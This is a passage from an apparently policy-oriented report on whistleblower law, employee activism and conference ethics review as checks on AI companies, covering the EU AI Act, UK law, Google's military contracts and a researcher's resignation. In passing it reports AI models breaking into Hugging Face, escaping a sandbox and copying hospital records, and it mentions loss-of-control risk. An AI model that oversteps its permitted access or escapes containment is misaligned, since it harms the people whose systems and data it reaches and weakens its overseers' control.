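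Ruth's company plans to release its model on Thursday, so she cannot wait three months for an authority to respond. To go public, she would probably have to rely on the exception for imminent danger. The Directive gives a risk of irreversible damage as an example of such a danger, so her case would be stronger if the company planned to publish the model's weights, which nobody could recall afterwards.

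A non-disclosure agreement cannot stop a report that meets these conditions. The whistleblower is not liable for revealing confidential information, including trade secrets, if she had reasonable grounds to believe that revealing it was necessary to expose the breach. She cannot waive this right by contract. She can still face prosecution if she committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get the information.

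If a researcher sues over a dismissal, she has to show only that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the dismissal was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had duly justified grounds for it. In California, she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal.

This difference would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers, because an employer that refused to explain the dismissals to the court would probably lose. The researchers would still have to show that they had made a protected report. Private messages to METR probably would not count, because METR is not a public authority and a private message is not a public disclosure.

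### Breaches of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*) applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. According to the Commission, this protection would start on 2 August 2026. Before then, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), people who reported breaches of the Act had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless another EU law also covered the problem. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues that the Directive already covered the Act as a product safety law. That argument could still matter to someone who lost her job after reporting a breach in early 2026.

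Staff at frontier developers can report mainly breaches of the duties on general-purpose AI models. Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. OpenAI's staff made a similar complaint for years, and under this law an employee in Europe could take it to a regulator.

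Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have longer to comply, until August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An employee who finds a fault in one of those models before then may therefore have no breach to report.

### A report to the AI Office

The Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. It opened an online whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider can use it to report a breach. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents, and they can remain anonymous while answering the Office's questions through a secure inbox.

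The European Commission has a separate complaint form for the public, but people who use it must give their names and cannot use it to complain about breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on a model can complain about those breaches, but they must also give their names. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the accused provider may see the complaint file, which could discourage complaints from companies that depend on its model.

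Suppose Ruth works in her company's Dublin office and submitted her report on Monday 7 September 2026, three days before the release. The table applies the deadlines that Pingen gives.

| What the AI Office must do | Time limit | Latest date for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that it has received the report | 7 working days | 16 September |
| Tell her whether it can handle the case | 14 working days | 25 September |
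| Tell her what it has done about the report | 3 months | 7 December |
| The same, in exceptional cases | 6 months | 7 March 2027 |

All of these dates fall after the release. The Office could act faster, but no deadline requires it to.

According to AIWI, three staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI gave the Office limited advice on the tool and says it cannot verify these protections in practice. Even if the Office keeps Ruth's name secret, its questions could identify her. If it asked the company about two particular results out of forty, her managers would quickly guess who had reported them. If it asked about all the company's tests for dangerous biological knowledge, she would be safer, but the company might leave out the two results that matter.

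The Office usually starts with an informal "technical compliance dialogue". It can then demand documents, get access to the model for testing, and require the company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

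The Office may not have enough staff to use these powers often. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit has 36 people. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some requests concerned the safety and security of advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, an omission the Office could discover without a whistleblower.

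The European Commission's page about the whistleblower tool includes no figures on how often people use it. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission annual statistics on reports to national authorities, where these are available centrally, but this does not cover reports to the AI Office, which is an EU body. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the tool receives many useful reports, many false alarms or almost nothing. A low number would also be hard to interpret, because staff might not know about the tool, might not trust it or might have seen few breaches.

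### Research that never reaches the market

Suppose a company in Paris is training a model to rewrite its own training code and does not plan to sell it. An engineer on the team who thinks the safeguards are reckless may have no breach of the AI Act to report, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. It also exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, contains both exemptions. By contrast, SB 53 can apply to a company as soon as it starts training a large enough model.

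These exemptions are useful because researchers have to build and test dangerous behaviour to understand it, and a law that treated every unfinished model as a product would make safety research harder too. But an unreleased model can still cause harm, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

The engineer could argue that the exemptions do not apply. The first exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though a model's accidental escape from its sandbox may not count as such testing. The Act also treats an AI system as in service once a company supplies it for its own use in the EU. If staff in Paris used the model to write the company's software, the engineer could argue that the company had put it into service. The company might reply that it uses the model only for research. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the law would protect someone who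 reported a risk that arose only from internal use.

This uncertainty could help the engineer, because she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the Directive covers her information. If lawyers disagree about internal use, a court might find her belief reasonable even if it decides that the Act did not apply. However, she would learn the court's view only after reporting and perhaps losing her job.

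Other EU laws still apply to exempt research. If the model copied patients' records from a hospital's server, she could report a breach of data protection law. She could probably also report the danger beforehand if she had good evidence that a breach was very likely.

The AI Office also welcomes reports about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", so it might read her warning about the Paris project even if the project is legal. But this invitation does not give her legal protection, and the Office could not use its powers under the Act to stop research that the Act exempts.

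### An employee in San Francisco

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. An employee in San Francisco can report her company's breaches to the AI Office, but the Office cannot protect her from retaliation, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* notes. According to Koivula and Koch, the Directive protects people who work in the EU, even under a foreign contract, and people elsewhere whose employment contracts fall under EU law. A San Francisco employee with an ordinary Californian contract meets neither condition.

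SB 53 would not fill the gap, because it does not protect reports to the AI Office. She could send the same information to California's attorney general if it also showed a breach of SB 53 or a catastrophic risk. AIWI suggests another possibility, a separate report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission if the company materially misled its shareholders.

She might still prefer the AI Office because it can demand access to the model and its staff may understand her evidence better than a general law enforcement agency would. Her main safeguard would then be anonymity.

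The Act defines placing a general-purpose model on the market as making it available for the first time in the EU. If her company launched a model in the United States in September and in Europe in November, she might therefore have no breach to report until November, and she might never have one if the company didn't launch the model in Europe at all.

### The delay to the high-risk duties

In July 2026 the EU postponed another large part of the AI Act, its main duties on high-risk AI systems. For systems used in fields such as recruitment, education, migration and biometrics, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready, which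 made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The delay limits what people can report. For example, an engineer might find that her company never properly checked whether its recruitment software rejects qualified women. If the Act's high-risk duties already applied, she could report the missing checks as an infringement. Until December 2027, she has to find another law the company has broken. Data protection law might help if the company misused applicants' personal data, but employment discrimination is not among the areas the Directive lists, though national law may go further. She would also struggle to report a future breach of the high-risk duties, because the company could still fix the software before the duties apply.

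An employee whose company's system gives hospitals wrong drug doses would be in a better position. The Directive already covers breaches of EU rules on product safety and public health, even though the high-risk duties for systems built into medical devices will not apply until August 2028.

Staff at frontier developers lose less from the delay, because it does not affect the duties on general-purpose models. The July changes also gave people something new to report. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and systems whose providers fail to take reasonable precautions against it. An engineer could therefore report that her company had released an image generator without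 adequate filters.

### Protected disclosures in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for putting the Directive into national law, so its whistleblowers rely mainly on the Employment Rights Act 1996. Under the Act, a worker makes a qualifying disclosure if she reveals information that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of failure. These include crimes, breaches of legal obligations, environmental damage and dangers to anyone's health or safety. The failure may have already happened, be happening now or be likely to happen, and the worker is also protected if she reveals that someone is covering it up.

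A danger to health or safety can qualify even if it breaks no law and threatens only one person. If Ruth worked in London and reasonably believed that the model was likely to endanger someone, she could tell her manager without estimating whether it might kill 50 people. However, two odd results out of forty may not make the danger "likely".

Protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. A qualifying disclosure to an employer is protected without further conditions. If Ruth went to a regulator on the government's official list, she would also need to reasonably believe that the information was substantially true and fell within that regulator's remit. The conditions for telling a journalist are stricter still. She must not act for personal gain, and going to the press must be reasonable in the circumstances. She normally needs a further reason, such as having already told her employer,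 or expecting retaliation or a cover-up. The Act relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures.

British law could also protect a London employee who reports a breach of the EU's AI Act to her employer, because it covers breaches of foreign legal obligations. But the AI Office is a foreign authority, so to be protected when using its whistleblower tool, she would probably have to meet conditions much like those for telling a journalist.

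Section 43J of the Act voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, as IBTimes UK explains. But the rest of a clause such as Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism may remain valid, so an employee who wants to speak has to work out whether her disclosure is protected, and a lawyer may be able to tell her only that it probably is.

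A small doubt about whether the law protects her can keep a researcher quiet. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that her disclosure qualifies for protection, but would lose £300,000 in pay and legal costs if she were wrong. Her expected loss from speaking is £30,000, and she may gain nothing personally. Even if she is right, she might spend months in a dispute with a company that can afford more lawyers.

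Section 43J also sets no penalty for writing such a clause, so a company that includes one risks little beyond being unable to enforce it. By contrast, the Directive requires member states to penalise people and companies that hinder reporting, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission can fine companies for agreements that stop people from contacting it.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 has since widened the law slightly by adding sexual harassment to the failures that a qualifying disclosure can reveal, but this does little for someone worried about a dangerous model. MPs and peers have also proposed an independent Office of the Whistleblower in several private members' bills, which rarely become law without government support. Under some versions, the office would set standards for handling reports, give advice and order compensation. If the office could tell an engineer whether her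 disclosure qualified before she made it, a void clause forbidding disclosure would be much less likely to deter her.

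## Employees who organise, sign letters or resign

Whistleblower laws rarely help an employee who objects to something legal, such as her company selling AI to an army or racing a rival to build a more powerful model. She can still object with her colleagues or resign. Either can hurt an AI company, because it depends on a fairly small number of skilled people.

### Where staff get their leverage

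*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) examines campaigns by AI researchers and other technology workers between 2013 and 2019. Haydn Belfield explains their successes partly through bargaining power, meaning one side's ability to harm the other if they fail to agree, and to avoid or withstand harm itself. A dispute can badly harm AI companies because they struggle to replace skilled researchers and cannot operate with only a few staff. The researchers can withstand a dispute more easily than most workers. In 2018, AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares, and many could find a similar job elsewhere. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who advised researchers in 2019 to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply.

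A company can dismiss one engineer who objects to a project without losing much else. But if it dismisses fifty people who signed the same letter, it may have to abandon the project, and the people it hopes to hire will hear about it.

Researchers can also put pressure on an organisation that does not employ them. In April 2018, 50 researchers said they would boycott all of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres, which was working with the arms company Hanwha Systems, would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. It may never have planned to, in which case it gave up little by saying so.

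In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. Their protest helped end the company's practice of forcing such disputes into private arbitration, but only for full-time staff. Employees at several technology companies also wrote open letters against contracts with US immigration agencies, with less clear results.

Belfield also found weaknesses in employees' position. Few technology workers belong to unions, and NDAs can keep people quiet even after they leave. Researchers' leverage would also shrink if universities trained enough new ones to meet demand. Estimates of the world's supply of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, so it was unclear how scarce they were. People working in AI did seem unusually willing to leave. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16 percent of them had left a company because they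 worried that its products might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers.

### Project Maven

The best-known campaign began in March 2018, when Google employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. In April, about 3,000 of them signed an open letter opposing Google's involvement. Andrias recounts in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that they also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to plan protests.

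In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles, including commitments not to develop technology for weapons or surveillance. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

Google kept to its contract decision but later changed its principles. According to People Matters' *Around 600 Google employees ask CEO Sundar Pichai to stop AI work*, it removed the principles' specific references to weapons and surveillance in 2025. It won Pentagon contracts for AI and cloud services that year, and in March 2026 it announced that it would supply AI agents for unclassified military work.

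The employees had persuaded Google to change a decision but had gained no say over later ones, and Google could rewrite its principles without asking them. Two employees anticipated this problem in 2018 while campaigning against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine Google was developing for China. In an anonymous email that Belfield quotes, they called protesting against one project at a time "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

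### The 2026 letter on classified work

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. Many worked at DeepMind, and more than 20 were directors or vice presidents, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, among other uses. They asked for a complete refusal because Google's staff could not see what the military did with the company's models on a classified network, and so could not object to harmful uses.

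The Pentagon argued that it needed AI for "all lawful uses" and that US law and military procedures were sufficient limits. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* reports that this did not reassure the signatories. Earlier that month, President Trump had threatened to bomb every bridge and power plant in Iran, which legal experts said would violate international law.

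Google did not publicly answer the letter. Four days later, on 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use AI on classified networks. Google was one of them, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* reports that the deal allows "any lawful use". Google says it applies oversight to its public-sector work.

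The letter had about a fifth as many signatures as the 2018 Maven letter. Refusing had also become riskier since then. In February the Pentagon had cut off Anthropic for seeking a contract term against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation it had previously used only for companies tied to US adversaries. OpenAI had then signed its own classified deal. Sam Altman said he was confident that the contract would prevent the same two uses. Google's managers could therefore expect that refusing would anger the government and hand the work to a competitor. The negotiations were also well advanced, so the letter may have come too late.

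Belfield described military AI as a contest between employees, managers and the government, in which each could block a change that the other two wanted. The 2026 deal suggests that employees can block a change only if managers would rather give in than risk losing their staff.

Some Google staff have left, but the company has kept its Pentagon contracts. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a director had resigned over the contracts. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, whose own contracts forbade them to criticise Google, left DeepMind in the autumn. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were about to.

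### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He claimed that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press told him in private that they were afraid. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, in the International Business Times, quotes much of the thread, including his view that many people at OpenAI had not understood how much was at stake.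 He wrote that people at Anthropic did understand, but thought nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to build superintelligence first. He called this "a hubristic gamble" that no private company should take.

He was warning about future systems. He told CNN that current models might cause a lot of damage by hacking infrastructure but were not intelligent enough to cause human extinction. He feared that once AI could improve itself, it would advance faster than people could supervise it.

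Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, expected the pressure to race to force the company to cut corners on safety, although he had not seen it do so to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He did not accuse it of breaking its promises. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal article, says he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts sincere. He had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

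Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that current models did not pose this threat and that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads the company's research on supervising very capable models, recommended the thread in a personal capacity.

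Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, MPR News, 2026) and issued no detailed rebuttal in the following days. It had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Much of the thread would have been awkward to deny, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often warned about the same dangers and called for the industry to slow down. Coxon and Anthropic mainly disagreed about whether a careful company should take part in the race. If rivals will build the technology anyway, a careful developer at the front could set standards for them and show governments what is possible. But it also gives those rivals someone to chase, and Coxon complained that AI companies were using their fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster.

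Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in Fortune that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, and thought the reach and the political moment were new, more so than the argument. Forlini (2026), also in Fortune, objected that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling them what to do. Coxon did suggest some measures in interviews, including a temporary ban on making models more capable, but did not explain how anyone would enforce it.

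It is hard to say whether the resignation changed what the companies did. Altman pledged later that month to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, during a wider debate about the pace of frontier AI development. But the companies were already under pressure over their models' break-ins that summer, so they might have made similar promises even if Coxon had stayed.

### Quitting or staying

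Coxon is no longer certain that he was right to leave. In November he told an audience at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

Employees who stay can see plans early, argue against them and help to make models safer. They can also join a later protest, and the company has more to lose when current staff protest than when former staff do. This influence achieves little if they never use it, or if managers listen politely and carry on as before, as OpenAI's executives did when two employees warned them about poor monitoring. Employees also have a financial reason to overestimate their influence, because many lose shares if they leave early.

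Another argument for staying is that the company would replace anyone who resigned with someone less cautious. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 researchers worry about extreme risks. If all 100 resign and the company hires 90 replacements, only one in ten of whom is worried, its research staff shrinks by 1 percent, but the number of worried researchers falls from 100 to 9. Managers would then hear far fewer objections, and the research would continue at almost the same speed.

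This argument conflicts with Belfield's explanation of why staff have leverage. A researcher's threat to leave gives her little leverage unless she is hard to replace, and if she is, her departure slows the company down. Whether leaving does good probably depends on her job. Someone who makes models more capable, as Coxon did, contributes directly to the race she objects to, so her absence does some good even if the company partly replaces her. If someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour leaves, the next release may be less safe, especially at a company with few safety staff.

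A public resignation can also show outsiders that a researcher is sincere, particularly if she gives up a lot of money by leaving. As an invented example, suppose people think there is a 20 percent chance that a researcher truly believes her company is reckless. She posts a warning, which costs her no money. If 80 percent of researchers with that belief would post one, and 40 percent of the others would do so for attention, the chance that she believes it rises to only 33 percent. Suppose instead that she resigns and gives up valuable shares. If 20 percent of the believers would do this but only 1 percent of the others, the chance rises to 83 percent. These percentages measure only her sincerity, and she could still be wrong about the danger.

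Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and he told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). But he still owned shares in OpenAI. When a Stanford professor asked why he had not given them up, he called them "blood money" and said he liked money. A few days later he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The OpenAI shares gave him no obvious reason to exaggerate, since a crackdown on AI companies would probably reduce the shares' value, but they made it easier for critics to question how seriously he took his own warning.

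An employee could also stay but refuse work she considers harmful. One commenter on the LessWrong post *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* expects companies would usually sideline such a person, because dismissing her could make her a martyr. She would keep her inside knowledge but lose much of her influence. Another commenter thinks resigning publicly would have more effect, and gives Coxon as an example.

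An employee could threaten to resign unless the company makes a specific change. This is more useful than resigning outright, because the company can still act to keep her, but she has to be willing to leave. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recommends that people considering any of these steps first contact Psst, a nonprofit that gives technology workers legal advice. He warns that companies check how often each employee has opened a leaked document and suspect people who complained internally about the same matter. An employee who follows the usual advice to raise a concern with her managers first may therefore find it harder to stay anonymous later.

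### Unions and looser staff groups

Alexander also argues for organising. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff supports employees who want to organise and is looking into more ways to help, some of which rely on the National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on unions and strikes.

The Act protects "concerted activity", which usually means two or more employees acting together over their pay or working conditions, with or without a recognised union. According to Alexander, two OpenAI employees could put up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union", and the company could not lawfully dismiss them for belonging to the group, planning demands together or striking over working conditions. It could, however, hire replacements during a strike and then have no jobs for the strikers to return to.

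A formal union has stronger rights. If most of the workers vote for one in a secret ballot, the company has to bargain with it in good faith but does not have to agree to anything. In return, the law restricts the union's campaigning on matters unrelated to work. Alexander expects staff at AI companies to prefer looser groups for this reason.

The protection depends heavily on what the employees ask for. These examples follow his reading of the law, which courts have not tested in a case involving an AI company.

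| Demand | Protection against dismissal for striking |
|---|---|
| Protect staff who report dangers | Probably, because it concerns how the company treats employees |
| Hire more people for the safety team | Probably, because staffing is a workplace issue |
| Do not automate AI research | Probably, because it threatens researchers' jobs |
| Do not build a model that could kill everyone | Probably not, because the danger is no worse for employees than for everyone else |
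| Do not sell AI to the military | Probably not, unless the contract changes employees' own work |

Staff can still strike over the last two demands, but the company may fire them for it. Alexander thinks this matters less for top AI researchers than for most workers, because they are nearly irreplaceable and firing dozens of them would be a public relations disaster. He may be right about a few dozen famous researchers, but an ordinary engineer or a junior policy employee has less of this protection and would have to hope that colleagues stood by her.

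The Act also excludes supervisors and independent contractors. The directors and vice presidents who signed the 2026 Google letter probably count as supervisors, so the most influential signatories may have had the least legal protection. Contractors who test models for an hourly fee would also lack the Act's protection.

Staff at rival AI companies might be able to coordinate a slowdown in research when their employers cannot. Two companies that agreed to slow their research could break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors, but Alexander argues that agreements between groups of workers get less scrutiny. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model that writes down less of its reasoning, because they fear that Anthropic will build one first. Staff at both companies could promise to strike if their own employer went ahead, so neither company would need to fear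 that the other would build it first. He admits that this might be on the edge of legality, particularly if it looked like a secret deal between the chief executives or had no connection with working conditions. Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model.

He suggests that unions could also help companies make credible promises. Google's staff had no way to hold the company to its 2018 principles. A fixed-term union contract could include a similar commitment, and Google would have to negotiate before changing it. Google would first have to agree to include it, however, and a US company can refuse to bargain over matters unrelated to working conditions.

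Technology workers have been slow to join unions. Andrias reports that unions represent only 1.3 percent of workers in American professional and technical services, compared with 6 percent across the private sector. The usual explanation is that these workers are well paid and see themselves as professionals on the same side as management. She argues that the same culture can lead them to protest, because people who chose their careers to benefit society feel betrayed when their employer does something they consider harmful.

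DeepMind's UK staff voted to unionise in May 2026, partly over military work, which Lovely describes as a first for a frontier AI company. Bansal (2026) reports in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI models. The Meta workers were defending their own privacy and jobs, though, and a group that forms over such complaints may not want to strike over dangers to the public.

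Researchers who oppose automating their work may want different things. A company could promise them generous severance or guaranteed jobs, which would settle the workplace dispute without making self-improving AI any safer. Many own shares that would lose value if the company fell behind. Belfield considered it an open question whether the AI community would stay united as it grew, particularly over military work.

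Another objection is that nobody elected these employees. An elected government decides how to defend the country, and a few hundred well-paid engineers could frustrate its decisions by refusing to supply the technology. They might also block a project that most of the public wants. Employees can reply that they are only withholding their own work, and that the government remains free to hire someone else. This reply is weaker when the employees are hard to replace.

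AI researchers' leverage may not last. Lovely argues that their power is near its peak because they are building systems that could replace them, and Alexander thinks the replacement could begin as soon as 2027. If they are right, a strike that would stop a company's research today might only slow it if held a few years from now, so managers who expect this have a reason to delay negotiations.

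## Peer review of research harms

Scientists can hold one another accountable by withholding publication. In machine learning, researchers publish mainly at conferences, where a few volunteers from the field review each paper. Academics and doctoral students need accepted papers to find jobs, so reviewers have some power over them. Traditionally, reviewers judged whether a paper was correct, new and important, and paid little attention to how the work might affect other people.

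### The proposal of 2018

In March 2018 the Future of Computing Academy, a group of young computer scientists chaired by Brent Hecht of Northwestern University, proposed that reviewers should also ask about harm. In a blog post, later reissued as the paper *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), the group complained that computer scientists describe the benefits of their work and almost never the drawbacks. The group compared this to medical researchers writing about what a treatment cures and ignoring its side effects.

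Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to insist that authors discuss all reasonable effects of their work, good and bad, and support their claims with references. Someone who applies for a grant to automate a common office task, for example, would have to discuss what happens to the people who do that task now. They also wanted authors to suggest laws or further research that could reduce the harm. As a first test of which harms are "reasonable", they suggest any relevant harm that has had significant media coverage. This test is easy to apply, but it would miss new kinds of harm that journalists haven't yet written about.

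They advise reviewers to be very critical of a grant proposal if the project would do more harm than good even with such measures, because taxpayers should not have to pay for research that hurts them. They would still publish a finished paper that disclosed the harm. But they think universities should count a pattern of harmful projects against a researcher in hiring and promotion, as they already do with plagiarism. Gibney (2018), in *The ethics of computer science*, described the peer review proposal in the journal Nature as a rule that authors disclose harms or risk rejection.

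Hecht and colleagues argue that authors already predict how people will use their work whenever they claim it will benefit society, so they can put the same effort into predicting harms. This is a fair reply to authors who make large claims but object that nobody can predict how people will use a discovery. It works less well for a mathematician who proves a theorem about learning algorithms and claims no benefit beyond the theorem.

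Conferences later adopted the idea of disclosure but not the career penalty, though they have the means to impose one. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), for instance, keeps a list of people who break its rules on honest reviewing and may share it with other conferences. But ICML does not add researchers to that list for choosing a harmful topic.

### From a statement to a checklist

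In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a thematic analysis of a sample of 300 of these statements. They covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other subjects. They varied in how specific and how certain they were, and in whether they covered effects on people or only technical gains such as efficiency. Some researchers also recommended ways to prevent the harms they described.

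For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the papers at the 2020 conference, nearly 1,900 of them. They compared how willing authors were to discuss harms as well as benefits, by country, subject and type of employer. They concluded that a requirement to write these statements needs the right incentives, clear guidance, and open discussion of what authors write. Both studies examined only the text, so they cannot show whether writing a statement led anyone to change a project.

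By the time the second study came out, NeurIPS had dropped the compulsory statement. Since 2021, authors have instead filled in a checklist that also covers topics such as whether others can reproduce the results. The conference adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023, according to NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). The table gives the 2026 rules at NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), three of the field's leading conferences.

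| Conference | What authors must provide on ethics | Who can reject a paper on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A checklist; no separate statement | Program chairs, in extreme cases |
| ICML | An impact statement, which may be a ready-made sentence | Program chairs, in extreme cases |
| ICLR | An acknowledgement of its Code of Ethics; a statement is optional | The conference, at any point |

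In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) still expects authors to consider possible harms, but they can discuss them anywhere in the paper. The discussion counts towards the page limit, so it leaves less space for results. At ICML, the impact statement does not count towards the limit. ICML also supplies a sentence that authors can copy word for word, saying that their work has many potential consequences and none needs highlighting. Hecht and colleagues had expected authors to produce boilerplate like this and thought it would still be better than silence. It is hard to see how a sentence written by the conference makes anyone think harder about harms, though ICML does warn authors that their choice to use it will be apparent if a reviewer later raises an ethical concern.

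ICML's *Research Ethics* also tells authors that they need not fully address risks from applying general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". Heather Douglas's standard, discussed earlier, would also excuse authors for harms that no competent colleague could foresee. But a speculative harm may be foreseeable. Many researchers can imagine how a better method for automating AI research might contribute to a loss of control, even if they disagree about how likely that is. ICML's wording would probably let the method's inventors leave out that risk.

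ICLR recommends an ethics statement of up to a page only if authors think their paper raises ethical questions. It has kept this statement optional for 2027, but now requires every author to include a statement on how they used AI. The conference's code obliges researchers to report signs of risks that might result in harm. It also lets them reveal confidential information to appropriate authorities if it is evidence of a violation of the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself. An employee with an NDA could not rely on this permission in court, because the code is only a condition of taking part in the conference.

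### One paper, step by step

Suppose Hana, a doctoral student, submits a NeurIPS paper on copying anyone's voice from five seconds of speech. She writes that the method could help people who have lost their voices but does not mention fraud.

The ordinary reviewers are the first to read Hana's paper, mainly for its technical merit. One of them worries that criminals could use the method to impersonate people's relatives on the phone. If he thinks the problem is clear, he should report it directly to the area chair, the senior researcher who manages the paper's reviews. If he wants an expert's opinion, he can flag the paper for ethics review and tick a category such as "deception and harassment". The area chair can also flag it.

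The conference then assigns volunteer ethics reviewers. NeurIPS (2026) asked each volunteer to review up to five papers, mainly between 6 and 20 July, with a further period for late requests until 13 August. Ethics reviewers generally do not know who wrote the paper. Their comments go to Hana, the other reviewers and the area chair, and Hana can answer them.

Ethics reviewers usually recommend that authors discuss a problem more fully. They can also suggest more experiments, a different dataset, better documentation, or limits on who can obtain the code. In Hana's case, they might ask her to test whether existing software can detect her fake voices, and to release the code only to people who agree to conditions. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. The area chair considers their advice together with the technical reviews. The program chairs, who run the selection of papers for the whole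 conference, can make acceptance depend on particular changes. In extreme cases, they can reject a paper for ethical reasons however good the science is. NeurIPS says that when it has rejected papers this way in the past, it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

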